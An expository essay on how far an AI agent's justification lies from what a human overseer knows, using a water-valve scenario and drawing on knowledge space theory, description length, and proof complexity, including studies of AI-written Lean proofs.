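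Fogelin's larger claim is that some clashes of principle can't be resolved by any rational procedure. Ordinary arguments work because people share a great deal that they don't mention. For example, two people discussing whether to buy the fish or the ice cream last both want fresh fish and unmelted ice cream, and they know the same roads. In a deep disagreement, the principles themselves conflict. Fogelin's example is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. The two sides may agree on all the history and statistics, yet one assumes that only individuals have moral claims and the other that groups have them too. Stating these principles openly doesn't help much, because each belongs to a system of beliefs that support one another.

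A dispute about item G would usually be ordinary, because both the agent and the operator are trying to keep people supplied with water, and the operator might change their mind on hearing how many households each option would affect. The dispute would be deep if the operator held that nobody may deliberately cut off one group of people to spare another, whatever the numbers. They could hold this while agreeing with the agent about everything else. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that such disagreements can exist, but thinks a single proposition is enough to cause one.

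Philosophers define deep disagreement in several ways, and some definitions would class it as a conceptual gap. *Folk and theoretical concepts of deep disagreements* surveys accounts based on conflicting norms, on commitments that people exempt from doubt, and on different understandings of the same concept.

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, replies to Fogelin that people can reach shared ground by arguing and don't need to start with it. They can reveal hidden strengths in their own position and weaknesses in the other, and may settle for a temporary compromise. Lugg admits that reason may not decide an issue immediately but thinks it can help to resolve it later. That seems right about public debates that last for decades, but it is little use to an operator who has ten minutes and can't wait years for a disagreement to be resolved.

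Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, also argues that deep disagreements can have rational resolutions. His reply depends on whether people may resolve a disagreement by suspending judgment, which Henderson (2020) examines. Suspending judgment may be reasonable when the question is what to believe, but at the valve it means leaving the valve open, which is one of the two options in dispute.

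A paper co-written by the philosopher Larry Wright offers a more useful distinction for the control room. It separates Fogelin's modest claim, that argument can't settle some disputes, from his more radical claim that nothing rational can. The operator has the authority to decide whether the district may lose its water. If the agent states item G and the operator rejects it, the dispute has a legitimate outcome even though neither has persuaded the other. So the decision can go ahead even if nobody can argue the operator out of a priority, provided that the agent states that priority. The operator's authority doesn't extend to factual assumptions, such as the continued doubling of the wave, which are true or false whatever the operator decides.

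### Reasons that the explainer can't state

In the cases so far, the agent could list what it knew, but people often can't do this. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million without being able to say how. He called such abilities tacit knowing. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) traces his phrase "we can know more than we can tell" to this example. A witness who can't describe a face can still help build a picture of it from a kit of drawn features, by judging whether each one matches the face they remember.

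There are at least two explanations of why some knowledge stays tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the physics of riding a bicycle can be fully explained in principle, but that people can't compute fast enough to ride by following the rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects this kind of explanation. It cites the decades engineers spent trying to write down experts' knowledge as rules for computer programs, and concludes that some knowledge is impossible to write down, even in principle. That history is good evidence that the task is very hard, but weaker evidence that it is impossible. Either way, an overseer with ten minutes gains little from a rule that is too long to use in that time.

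The agent that runs the water network might be in the same position. Suppose its forecast comes from a neural network trained on thousands of past logs, which recognises a dangerous pattern much as a person recognises a face. The agent could still list items A to F, but they would be a plausible reconstruction of its reasons, and the forecast might depend on features of the log that nobody has named. An operator who followed every step could then be checking an argument that did not produce the forecast.

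Something like Polanyi's kit could help here. The operator, or an engineer at a less busy time, could give the agent 20 old logs, ten of which came from pipes that later burst, and ask it to pick out those ten. If the agent did well, whoever ran the test could vouch for its skill, and the operator would have a reason to trust the forecast even though the agent can't explain how it made it.

Operators have tacit knowledge too. An operator who has listened to the same pumps for years may sense that something is wrong with a sensor without being able to say what. An agent that demanded reasons would lose this information. The protocols in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* would let the operator contribute it as a prediction or a recommended action, without an explanation, but only if the operator's hunches had a record good enough to calibrate.

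## Counting the missing steps with prerequisite graphs

If an agent knew which items its overseer lacked and which of those depended on others, it could count the steps to its conclusion and choose where to begin. Knowledge space theory does this for school subjects. The mathematician Jean-Paul Doignon and the cognitive scientist Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced it in 1985 because they thought test scores were too coarse to be useful. They wanted an assessment to show exactly which kinds of problem a student can solve, and therefore what the student is ready to learn next.

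### Knowledge states and fringes

The theory in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) starts from a list of items. In algebra, an item is a type of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients. A person's knowledge state is the set of items they have mastered. Many sets can't be anyone's knowledge state, because some items are prerequisites of others. If everyone who has mastered item q has also mastered item p, then p comes before q in the surmise relation, so called because a teacher who sees a student do q can surmise that the student can do p. A prerequisite graph shows this relation as arrows, and a set of items is a possible state only if it contains every prerequisite of every item in it.

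A collection of states is a learning space if it meets two conditions:

- Learning smoothness: a person can get from any state to any larger state that contains it by mastering one item at a time.
- Learning consistency: if a person could learn an item next, then someone who knows everything that person knows, and more, either could learn it next too or already has it.

These conditions are plausible for school mathematics but can fail elsewhere. If two ideas make sense only together, nobody can learn either one first, which violates smoothness. Consistency fails when earlier learning makes later learning harder. An operator trained to dismiss regular ripples as sensor noise might find it harder than a newcomer would to take the pattern in the log seriously.

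Every state in a learning space has two fringes. The outer fringe contains the items a person in that state could learn next. The inner fringe contains the most advanced items they know, meaning those they could lose one at a time and still be in a possible state. Doignon and Falmagne report a theorem that the two fringes together identify the state, however many items it contains. A teacher can therefore describe what a student knows with two fairly short lists.

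### The valve as a graph

The seven items in the valve example form this graph:

A → B → C → F
D → E → F
G (no arrows)

An operator can't understand how waves reflect and add up (B) without knowing what a pressure wave is (A). Understanding how small waves build into a large one (C) requires B. The doubling (E) makes sense only to someone who knows about the repeating wave in the log (D). The forecast of a burst (F) depends on both C and E. The priority given to the whole city (G) depends on none of the others. The agent's conclusion, that the operator should let it close the valve, depends on F and G. This stretches the theory a little, since Doignon and Falmagne's items are problems a student can solve, while here having item D means knowing what the log shows and having G means accepting a priority.

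The distance from a listener to a conclusion is then the number of its prerequisites that the listener lacks. It differs from one person to another:

| Listener | Already has | Items missing | Longest missing chain | Can start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty operator | nothing | 7 | 4 (A, B, C, F) | A, D or G |
| Operator who has read the log | D, E | 5 | 4 (A, B, C, F) | A or G |
| Hydraulic engineer who hasn't read the log | A, B, C | 4 | 3 (D, E, F) | D or G |

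Seven items have 128 subsets, but only 26 of these are possible knowledge states. A person can have none of A, B and C, or just A, or A and B, or all three, which makes four possibilities. They can have neither D nor E, just D, or both, which makes three. That gives 12 combinations without F. F requires all five of these items, so it adds only one more. Each of the 13 can occur with or without G.

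The arrows also limit the order of an explanation. There are ten ways to interleave A, B and C with D and E while keeping each chain in order. F has to come after all five, and G can go in any of seven places, so the arrows allow 70 of the 5,040 possible teaching orders. An agent that opens with the burst forecast has chosen an order that can't work, because F isn't in the operator's outer fringe.

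### One listener or a team

A single listener has to learn every missing item, so the operator needs seven steps whatever the order. The longest chain matters more for a team. If two people each learn one item per round, one can take A, B and C while the other takes D, E and G. In the fourth round, they combine C and E to reach F. A third person wouldn't make this faster, because A, B, C and F have to be learned in sequence. A team of k people with n missing items needs at least n/k rounds, and at least as many rounds as there are items in the longest chain.

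A team can finish sooner only if its members trust each other's results without learning all the reasons for them. The person who learned about waves, for example, has to accept a colleague's word that the wave in the log is doubling, without having gone through D and E. If the person who approves the request must understand all of it, the count goes back to seven.

### Several routes to the same item

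The arrows in the valve graph all mean "and", so F needs both C and E. But often there is more than one way to reach an item. Doignon and Falmagne handle this with a surmise system, which lists the alternative sets of prerequisites for each item. In one of their examples, a set of ten algebra items, a student can take two routes to graphing a line from its equation. Both include plotting points and three items of basic arithmetic. One route adds graphing integer functions, while the other adds multiplying binomials and simplifying quotients with exponents.

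For a beginner, the route through integer functions is shorter, with five prerequisites instead of six. But a student who already knows the arithmetic, the binomials and the quotients can take the longer route and only has to learn to plot points before graphing lines. The route through integer functions would require this student to learn integer functions as well. The best explanation of a conclusion can therefore differ between two listeners even when neither has reached it yet.

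The operator at the valve could need fewer items if the agent had records from other cities in which waves that kept doubling like this one burst the main within a quarter of an hour. With these records as item H, the operator could accept F based on E and H, without learning how waves build. The missing items would then be D, E, H, F and G, five instead of seven. But the operator would still lack item A, so they couldn't see why the agent needs four minutes to close the valve slowly. They would also find it hard to judge whether the other cities' pipes were similar enough for the records to apply.

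When every arrow means "and", the agent can easily find the missing items by tracing the arrows back from the conclusion and crossing off what the listener already knows. When there are alternative routes, the agent has to search for the smallest set of items to teach. Suppose a conclusion needs X and Y. The listener can reach X through p alone or through q and r together, but can reach Y only through q and r. Taking the shortest route to each would mean teaching p, q and r, but q and r are enough for both. So the agent can't choose the best route to each item separately. If ten items each have two routes, there are up to 1,024 combinations to compare. In the worst case, the problem is as hard as set cover, a standard computer science problem with no known fast method that always finds the best answer.

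### Finding out what someone already knows

To use the graph, the agent also has to find out which state the operator is in. Seven independent items would take seven yes-or-no questions, but the arrows leave only 26 possible states, and five questions are always enough to tell them apart. The agent would need to ask the duty operator only four. If they say no to G, B, A and D, the agent can infer that they also lack C, E and F.

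ALEKS, a tutoring program that four to five million students use each year, does this on a much larger scale. Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues (2021) describe how it works from inside the company that makes it, in *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory*. ALEKS starts with a probability for each knowledge state, based on past students' results. It asks about an item the student has roughly a 50% chance of knowing. A correct answer raises the probabilities of the states that contain the item, and a wrong answer raises the others. It then picks the next question the same way. Because there are far too many states to list, ALEKS splits the items into groups and uses each answer to inform its estimates for the other groups too.

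ALEKS's college placement test covers 314 items. These have about 10⁹⁴ subsets, of which about 10²³ are possible states. If all the states were equally likely, even a method that halved the possibilities with every answer could need 77 questions. ALEKS asks at most 30, including a random extra question that it doesn't use to estimate the student's state. It needs so few because some states are much more common than others, and because it can stop while some items are still uncertain.

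The extra question tests the estimate. In about 2.8 million placement tests, ALEKS correctly predicted whether the student would get the extra question right 81.4% of the time. Students answered about half of these questions correctly, so guessing would have done little better than 50%. ALEKS's accuracy barely improved after the tenth question. Matayoshi (2021) found that using a neural network to decide when to stop could shorten ALEKS assessments by over 26% on average while keeping accuracy high.

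This is impressive for so few questions, but it is far from exact knowledge of someone's state. At 81.4% accuracy, about 58 of the 314 predictions would be wrong, though some of those errors would come from careless slips by students who knew the material. An agent with the same accuracy on the seven valve items would get all seven right only about 24% of the time, assuming independent errors. A tutor can correct its mistakes in the next lesson, but the agent at the valve may not have time for a second attempt.

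ALEKS also lets students answer "I don't know", and gives that answer about ten times the weight of a wrong one when it updates its probabilities. Students chose "I don't know" less often in the placement test, where a higher score could get them into a better course, than in a college algebra course they were already taking. An operator could also be reluctant to admit ignorance to an agent that asks for their authorization, which would make the agent's questions less informative.

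### Whether graph distance predicts difficulty

Cosyn and colleagues sort the items a student lacks into layers. The first layer contains the missing items that depend on no other missing item, and each later layer contains the items that become learnable once the student has learned the layers before it. For the duty operator, the layers are A, D and G, then B and E, then C, then F. The number of layers equals the number of items in the longest chain of missing items.

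Students correctly answered about 27% of the extra questions from the first missing layer. The rate fell with each further layer and was close to zero beyond about the eighth. For the most advanced items that ALEKS had classified as already known, the rate was about 70%. We would expect this pattern if distance in the graph measured something real. But items in distant layers also tend to be hard for everybody, so the figures don't separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty.

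Success rates for learning new material in ALEKS are high, but they are less informative than they look. ALEKS offers students only items from their outer fringe, so there is no comparison group of students who tried to learn items further away. Doignon and Falmagne report that, for a typical item in elementary school mathematics, students who chose it from their outer fringe succeeded in learning it 93% of the time. In later data from Cosyn and colleagues, success rates ranged from 81% in sixth-grade mathematics to 94% in college algebra.

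### Who draws the arrows

The traditional way to build a prerequisite graph is to ask experienced teachers whether a student who has failed one item is practically certain to fail another. For seven items there are 42 such questions, although earlier answers settle some of them. To find alternative routes, teachers also have to consider students who have failed several items at once, which brings the total to 441. Doignon and Falmagne say that experts answer these larger questions less reliably. ALEKS therefore uses student data to find cases where failing two items predicts failing a third. In courses with several hundred items, this removed 99% of the false states left by the questions about pairs.

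An agent that proposes something new has no such data, since no earlier overseers have tried to learn its reasons. It would probably have to draw the graph itself. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?*, Le and Abel (2025) asked 13 language models to list the prerequisites of 3,196 occupational skills and compared the lists with those in a European skills database. On one standard measure of text similarity, every model scored between 0.81 and 0.84 out of 1. But a list can resemble the right one and still omit a crucial item, and the scores don't measure whether a model can order the items.

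Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, set a stricter test. They gave six language models a short list of mathematical tasks, told them which ones a student had mastered, and asked for the outer fringe, the exact set of tasks the student could learn next. The models got the whole set right 61.3% of the time from descriptions alone, and 62.8% when they first had to draw the prerequisite graph. Supplying the graph raised the rate to 96.3%.

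One of their topics, the slope of a line, has seven items, as the valve example does. The models were right 36.4% of the time from descriptions, 25.8% when they drew their own graph and 98.5% when they had the correct one. So these models can use a correct graph well but are much worse at working out the prerequisites themselves. Some of their errors may be legitimate disagreements, because the reference graphs reflect the teaching order in a Swiss project, and students could perhaps learn some items in a different order.

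A program can follow the arrows without a language model. *Learning Sequences* (2008) gives a method that finds both fringes in one pass through the graph. For the duty operator, a program would strike out every item with an arrow from something the operator lacks. That removes B, C, E and F, leaving A, D and G.

An agent's own knowledge may also be a poor guide to what a person needs to know first. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026) compared eight language models with more than 18,000 students on school mathematics questions. When students answered a question correctly, they had also answered all its prerequisite questions correctly 72.7% of the time. For the best model, the figure was 48.2%, although it got far more questions right overall than the students did. Part of this gap may arise because each student attempted only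 some of the questions, so had fewer prerequisites to get right. Cui and colleagues also used a language model to label the concepts in each question, and only 79.3% of the labels they checked were correct. Still, a model that can reach an answer without the usual prerequisites may not notice that a human reader needs them.

Several groups combine automatic methods with human work or built-in rules. *SHAPE* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, uses a graph of linear algebra concepts that researchers drew by hand. Two language models labelled the concepts each problem requires, and the researchers settled the models' disagreements. *ProPRL* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to predict prerequisite arrows between concepts from course materials and student behaviour. It penalises the system for being confident that two concepts are prerequisites of each other, which would leave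 a learner with nowhere to start.

Graphs can also help check explanations. *Evaluating and Improving Pedagogical Fit in LLM-Based AI Tutors* (2026) describes using a graph of 85 Python programming concepts to detect when an AI tutor's answer relies on something the course hasn't taught yet. A similar check could stop an agent from sending the operator a forecast that depends on waves nobody has explained.

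### What counts as one item

The number seven depends on how finely you divide the explanation. If A, B and C became a single item, "waves in a pipe can build up", the operator would lack five items, with a longest chain of three. If A became three items (moving water has momentum, stopping it raises the pressure, and the rise travels along the pipe), the operator would lack nine, with a longest chain of six. The gap itself would be the same. Counts are comparable only within one graph, or between graphs that divide things equally finely. Measures in bits or proof steps are meant to be less arbitrary. Some items can also take much longer to explain than others.

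The right division depends on the listener. In an example from Loughborough University, a practised student can treat the equation 5x + 6 = 9 as one familiar thing, while a beginner has to keep track of several parts and how they relate. Similarly, a hydraulic engineer probably thinks of A, B and C as one idea. The definition of an inferential step gives a rough test. If the operator doesn't understand an item when they reach it, the agent needs to divide it further.

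People also forget items, whereas the basic theory assumes that a learner's state only grows. Cosyn and colleagues looked at questions that students met up to ten weeks after learning the material. For the most advanced items in a student's state, which supported nothing else the student knew, the proportion of correct answers dropped steeply in the first few days and levelled off at about 60%. For items with at least four layers of later learning above them, it stayed at around 80%. If the agent taught the operator about pressure waves last spring and the operator hasn't thought about them since, the agent's record of what the operator knows may be wrong.

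### How many new items a person can combine

A prerequisite graph doesn't show how much a person can keep in mind while learning. According to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that working memory holds about four items, plus or minus one, when people can't group items or draw on long-term memory. George Miller's older, better-known estimate is seven. The limit also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people could hold about eight digits but only one or two shaded cubes.

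Grouping helps because a group that someone knows well takes up about as much room in memory as a single item. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments in which people who couldn't silently rehearse a list remembered about three units, whether the units were single words or pairs of words they had learned together. If the operator has thoroughly learned A, B and C as one idea, it should take up one place instead of three.

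The educational psychologist John Sweller uses the term element interactivity for the number of things a learner must consider together to understand something. Ten unrelated facts can be easy to learn because the learner can take them one at a time, while a few facts that affect one another can be hard. In the valve example, the forecast has the highest interactivity because the operator has to connect how waves build with the doubling in the log.

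This gives the agent a reason to prefer some of the 70 teaching orders. Suppose the operator can stop keeping an item in mind once they have learned everything that directly depends on it. In the order A, B, C, D, E, F, G, they hold at most three items in mind at once, counting the one they are learning. If the agent starts with A, D and G because all three are available, the operator has to hold four when they reach the next item. That is Cowan's average limit, which leaves no room for other thoughts, such as the pump schedule. Putting the items on a screen would help because the operator could look back at C while reading E, but they would still have to think about both together to understand F.

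## Description length and proof length as measures of the distance

A count of missing items depends on how finely someone divides the explanation. Theoretical computer science has two measures that don't start from a list of items. Description length counts the bits the agent would have to send, and proof length counts the steps from what the listener accepts to the conclusion. Both capture part of the distance, but either can be badly wrong about a particular person.

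### Bits the listener still needs

The conditional description length K(x|y) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces x when given y. Let y be everything the overseer knows and x be what the agent has to convey. If y contains x, K(x|y) is close to zero, because a short program can copy x from y. If y has nothing to do with x, the program has to contain all of x in compressed form.

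Shared background shortens the message. Suppose the agent and the hydraulic engineer both have a handbook of 1,024 phenomena that includes items A, B and C. A ten-bit number picks out any entry, so the agent can identify all three in 30 bits. The operator doesn't have the handbook, so the agent has to send the entries themselves. If each entry has 400 characters, at eight bits per character, the three take 9,600 bits. Compression would reduce this, but not to anywhere near 30 bits.

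x has to be the agent's justification, meaning the items that would let the operator see why closing the valve is right. If x were only the recommendation, one bit would be enough to say whether to close the valve or leave it open. Every listener would then be about one bit away from every yes-or-no conclusion, however implausible they found it.

Even then, K(x|y) does not depend on the order of an explanation's steps. The description length of two steps together is the length of the first plus the length of the second given the first, apart from a small correction, whichever comes first. All 5,040 orderings of the steps in the valve explanation therefore have nearly the same total length, although the operator could follow only 70 of them.

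The measure also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes the result by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two. This difference is negligible for a very long proof, but it could easily exceed the engineer's 30 bits.

No program can compute K for every x. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose description length exceeds a million bits. The second program would be far shorter than a million bits and would itself be a description of that string, which is a contradiction. Compression software can put an upper bound on a description length, but no general method can show that nothing shorter exists.

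A language model can give a similar upper estimate for a reader with a known background. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, trained a simple model on mathlib, a large library of mathematics that hundreds of people wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. With this model, unseen text from mathlib took 5.15 bits per token to encode, and proofs by an OpenAI model took 7.00. But 76% of the gap came from unfamiliar names for lemmas, hypotheses and definitions, and two proofs can use different names for the same reasoning.

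### Why a hard proof can have almost no description length

Suppose the agent has proved a theorem, and the listener knows what the theorem states and what counts as a valid proof. A short program could list every string of symbols, shortest first, check whether each one proves the theorem, and print the first that does. The same program works for every theorem, so the description length of the proof it prints, given the theorem, is never more than a small constant. By this measure, the listener is already close to having a proof.

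The search would be hopeless in practice. A 300-bit string is only about 40 characters of text, but there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ such strings. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to check them all.

The physics of the valve has the same problem. An operator who knew Newton's laws and the basic properties of water could in principle derive items A to C, so K(x|y) would be close to zero for all three. The log is different because the operator could not deduce what the sensors recorded. Description length therefore measures missing evidence fairly well, though it also counts sensor noise that has no bearing on the decision. It badly underestimates the distance to anything the listener could work out only with unlimited time.

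One fix is to limit the time. Kᵗ(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x from y within t steps. Applied to a person, it measures how much the agent must tell an operator who has ten minutes to think. An engineer may need only a hint, because they can fill in the rest. The operator needs nearly every step, but given a year to study, they could also manage with a hint. The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined length and time into one measure by adding the program's length to the logarithm of its running time. A blind search for a 300-bit proof takes roughly 2³⁰⁰ steps, so its total on this measure is 300 bits or a little more, about the same as for receiving the proof.

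A time limit fixes the problem only if finding proofs is much harder than checking them. This is closely tied to the P versus NP question, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Lance Fortnow notes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that if the answer is yes, a computer could also efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long. These proofs would then have tiny description lengths even under a fairly modest time limit.

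The other repair is to measure the time itself. The physicist Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of x as the running time of the fastest program that produces x and is at most a few bits longer than the shortest such program. A row of a million zeros is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are also shallow, despite their long description, because the shortest program contains the results and only has to print them. A long proof that only a vast search could find is deep.

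Bennett rejected the ability to perform any computation in principle as a criterion of complexity, because it doesn't distinguish a system that is merely capable of complex behaviour from one in which that behaviour has occurred. Similarly, the operator may be capable of working out how pressure waves build but have never done it.

Depth can greatly overstate how much work a listener has left, because someone who receives a proof only has to check it. For decades, number theorists failed to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of certain functions. An OpenAI model then ruled them out in an eight-page proof. An expert could check a five-page version in a few hours, according to *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

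### Counting steps from what the listener accepts

Proof length is the number of steps needed to derive a statement from a stated set of accepted starting points. This measure suits a listener who already has the argument and wants to check it. It depends heavily on which lemmas (intermediate results proved once and then reused) the listener accepts.

Suppose a safe machine always remains safe after one more cycle. Using this rule twice proves Lemma 1, that a safe machine remains safe after two cycles. Using Lemma 1 twice proves Lemma 2, which covers four cycles. Each later lemma doubles the number of cycles in the same way, so Lemma 20 covers 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

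A listener who accepts each lemma once they have seen its proof can follow this in 20 steps. One who refuses to rely on lemmas must apply the original rule 1,048,576 times. At one step per second, the first listener finishes in 20 seconds and the second in about 12 days. A third listener needs only a step or two if they accept mathematical induction, the principle that whatever holds at the start, and carries over from each stage to the next, holds at every stage.

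The explosion in length comes from using each lemma twice. Each item in the valve explanation supports only one later item or the conclusion, so the operator would still have seven items to take in even if they treated none of them as settled.

Human-written mathematics looks more like the 20 lemmas. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia et al., 2026) measured how the entries in mathlib build on one another. An entry's written length stays about the same however many layers of definitions it rests on, but its length when every reference is expanded into primitive symbols grows exponentially with the number of layers. A mathematician can read the short version because they have already learned the layers beneath it.

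The proof about Landau–Siegel zeros shows how much length can vary with the intended reader. The original was eight pages long, and Bill Banks wrote a detailed 19-page explanation of it. Bryce Kerr then cut the proof to six pages, partly by using a classic result of David Masser's, and Ben Green cut it to five. A reader who doesn't know Masser's result may well find the conclusion easier to reach from the 19-page version than from the six-page one.

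Usually, nobody knows the shortest proof of a statement either. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Anthropic's proof came with 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's with 440,000, as 新智元 reports in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). As with compression software, the length of a known proof gives only an upper bound on the distance.

### What happens when a listener refuses lemmas or premises

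Logicians call the use of an intermediate result inside a proof a cut. In 1935, Gerhard Gentzen proved that a procedure called cut elimination can turn any proof in standard logic into one with no cuts. In an example from Aryal, a is at most b and b is at most c. A proof that a is at most c + 1 can first establish that a is at most c and then use that result. Cut elimination replaces each use of the intermediate result with a copy of its proof, so a result used in three places needs three copies.

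A listener who rejects every lemma can therefore still reach any conclusion that follows from their starting points, but perhaps only in theory. Richard Statman and V. P. Orevkov showed that, in the worst case, the length of the proof without lemmas grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The first four towers of twos are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth, 2 to the power 65,536, has 19,729 digits. Growth this fast requires lemmas of the form "if A, then B". Inserting the proof of such a lemma where the original proof applies it can create a new cut, which you then have to remove too.

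In *Don't eliminate cut* (1984), the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of an argument that takes a few pages with a handful of lemmas but wouldn't fit in the physical universe without them.

Few everyday proofs are like this. Aryal found that reusing repeated parts could at least halve the length of only 2.1% of the proofs in mathlib, though a few proofs would become between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times larger without their cuts. These figures cover only cuts within single proofs and treat the rest of the library as given, so they are much less dramatic than Aksenov's.

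A proof can also shrink enormously if the listener accepts one more premise. Gödel showed this in 1936 with what is now called his speed-up theorem. A standard example is the sentence "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is a set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.

If the sentence had a proof of fewer than a googolplex symbols, it would be false. Peano arithmetic could then prove that this short proof exists, which contradicts the sentence. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. This argument takes a few lines, but it assumes consistency, which Peano arithmetic can't prove about itself unless it is inconsistent. Someone who accepts only Peano arithmetic can still prove the sentence by checking that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols proves it, but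 that proof has at least a googolplex symbols.

Gödel's general result is that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, some statement has a proof of length n in the stronger system, while its shortest proof in the weaker system is longer than f(n). Large savings also occur for statements that are not about their own proofs. Harvey Friedman found a statement about tree diagrams that has a short proof from stronger axioms, but whose shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least as long as an exponential tower of 1,000 twos.

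Adding item H, the records of bursts in other cities, had a mild version of this effect, cutting the operator's missing items from seven to five. In the extreme cases, if an overseer rejects a single premise, the conclusion still follows from what the overseer accepts, but any explanation the agent could give without that premise would be too long for anyone to finish.

### Whether every true claim has a short proof

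Sometimes an agent needs to convince its overseer that no alternative will work. Suppose a network has 30 valves, each open or shut, and the agent reports that no setting protects the main while keeping every district supplied. A single good setting would refute this claim, and the operator could check that setting quickly. But the obvious proof of the claim goes through all 2³⁰ settings, about a billion. Is there always a shorter proof?

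Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow made this question precise in the 1970s. As the survey *Propositional proof complexity* explains, they defined a proof system as any method in which a computer can check proofs quickly, every true claim of this kind has a proof, and no false one does. They asked whether some system gives every true claim a proof of at most polynomial length, for example no longer than the square or cube of the claim's length. They proved that such a system exists if and only if NP = coNP. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short, quickly checkable proof, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has one.

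Nobody knows whether NP = coNP. If the two differ, then P ≠ NP. Fortnow's Computational Complexity post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) lists P versus NP as still open and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%, but a proof of P ≠ NP would still leave open whether NP = coNP. Krajicek (2026), in *On NP ∩ coNP proof complexity generators*, derives NP ≠ coNP from a hypothesis about how hard certain search problems are, but he also needs a further unproved assumption.

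More is known about weak proof systems. If n + 1 pigeons occupy n holes, two of them must share a hole. This is obvious if you can count, but in some systems without counting, the proof is exponentially long, according to Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026). Lacking one concept can therefore make a one-line argument impractically long. The same page lists the question as open for somewhat stronger systems that can work with remainders, such as whether a number is odd or even. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) makes progress on a restricted case.

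These results concern the worst claims of each size, so the operator can't use them to determine whether the agent's claim about 30 valves has a short proof. Most practical claims might have one. But an agent can't promise that it will always be able to give a short justification for "there is no alternative", even to an overseer who has every relevant fact and concept.

### How AI-written proofs use intermediate claims

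If lemmas shorten proofs so much, it matters whether AI systems use them well. Aryal compared mathlib with proofs by an OpenAI model. He compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of 524. The main measurements cover about 26,000 of OpenAI's proofs and 143,000 of mathlib's, all with at least ten steps. Because mathlib's reviewers polish and shorten contributions, the study also included a smaller comparison group from two human research efforts.

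Lean turns the text of a proof into a tree of elementary steps, and Aryal counted the steps in each tree. Stating an intermediate claim and referring to it adds a little length, so the claim shortens the proof only if the proof uses it often enough. If proving the claim takes p steps and the proof uses it u times, the claim saves (u − 1)p steps and adds u + 1. A claim with a ten-step proof saves 20 steps and adds four if it is used three times, but saves none and adds two if it is used once.

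For the second measurement, Aryal removes all the intermediate claims and looks for pieces of reasoning that repeat exactly. Aryal then compares how much the proof author's own claims can shorten the proof with how much naming every repeated piece worth naming could shorten it.

| | mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that their own intermediate claims make longer | 13% | 26% | 40% |
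| Available compression that the author's claims realise | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, for proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Average saving from the author's useful claims | 2.0% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Average saving available | 2.7% | 7.0% | 7.7% |

The last two rows convert Aryal's averages from bits into percentages. The OpenAI model's useful claims save slightly more than mathlib's. Its realised share is much lower because its proofs contain far more repetition. Even perfect use of that repetition would shorten its average proof by less than 8%, which would hardly matter to a human reader.

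Automation accounts for part of the gap. People writing Lean proofs can use commands that work out routine steps, and these commands often add long, repetitive justifications to the proof. About 21% of OpenAI's proofs use such commands, compared with 4% of mathlib's. Among proofs that use none, the gap in realised compression narrows from 31% versus 73% to 55% versus 86%. The gap also remains among proofs of similar size, except the very shortest.

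Aryal also checked the measuring program against theorems about the effects of removing cuts. At first, its results contradicted one theorem in more than half of the mathlib proofs to which that theorem applied. The program therefore had to be wrong, and Aryal traced the problem to how it read definitions and substitutions. After the corrections, its results agreed with the theorem in every case.

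Several first impressions changed after these checks. OpenAI's proofs are longer, with a median of 27 steps per theorem against 18.5, but this is mostly because they call more automation. They also seemed slightly more compressible when Aryal counted only the authors' own claims, but the difference disappeared among proofs without automation. In the first 67 projects, OpenAI's model appeared to save more than mathlib by reusing lemmas across a whole project, but with 94 projects the difference was no longer statistically significant.

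The finding that AI-written proofs contain more intermediate claims looks solid. *Lean Census* (2026) counted 0.81 to 3.22 per theorem in AI-written libraries and 0.21 to 0.64 in human-written ones. This may not be a fault. Aryal's method detects only identical repetition, so it misses the main purpose of many lemmas, which is to cover different cases with one general statement. Human authors also often include claims that save no steps, since 74% of the intermediate claims in mathlib are used only once.

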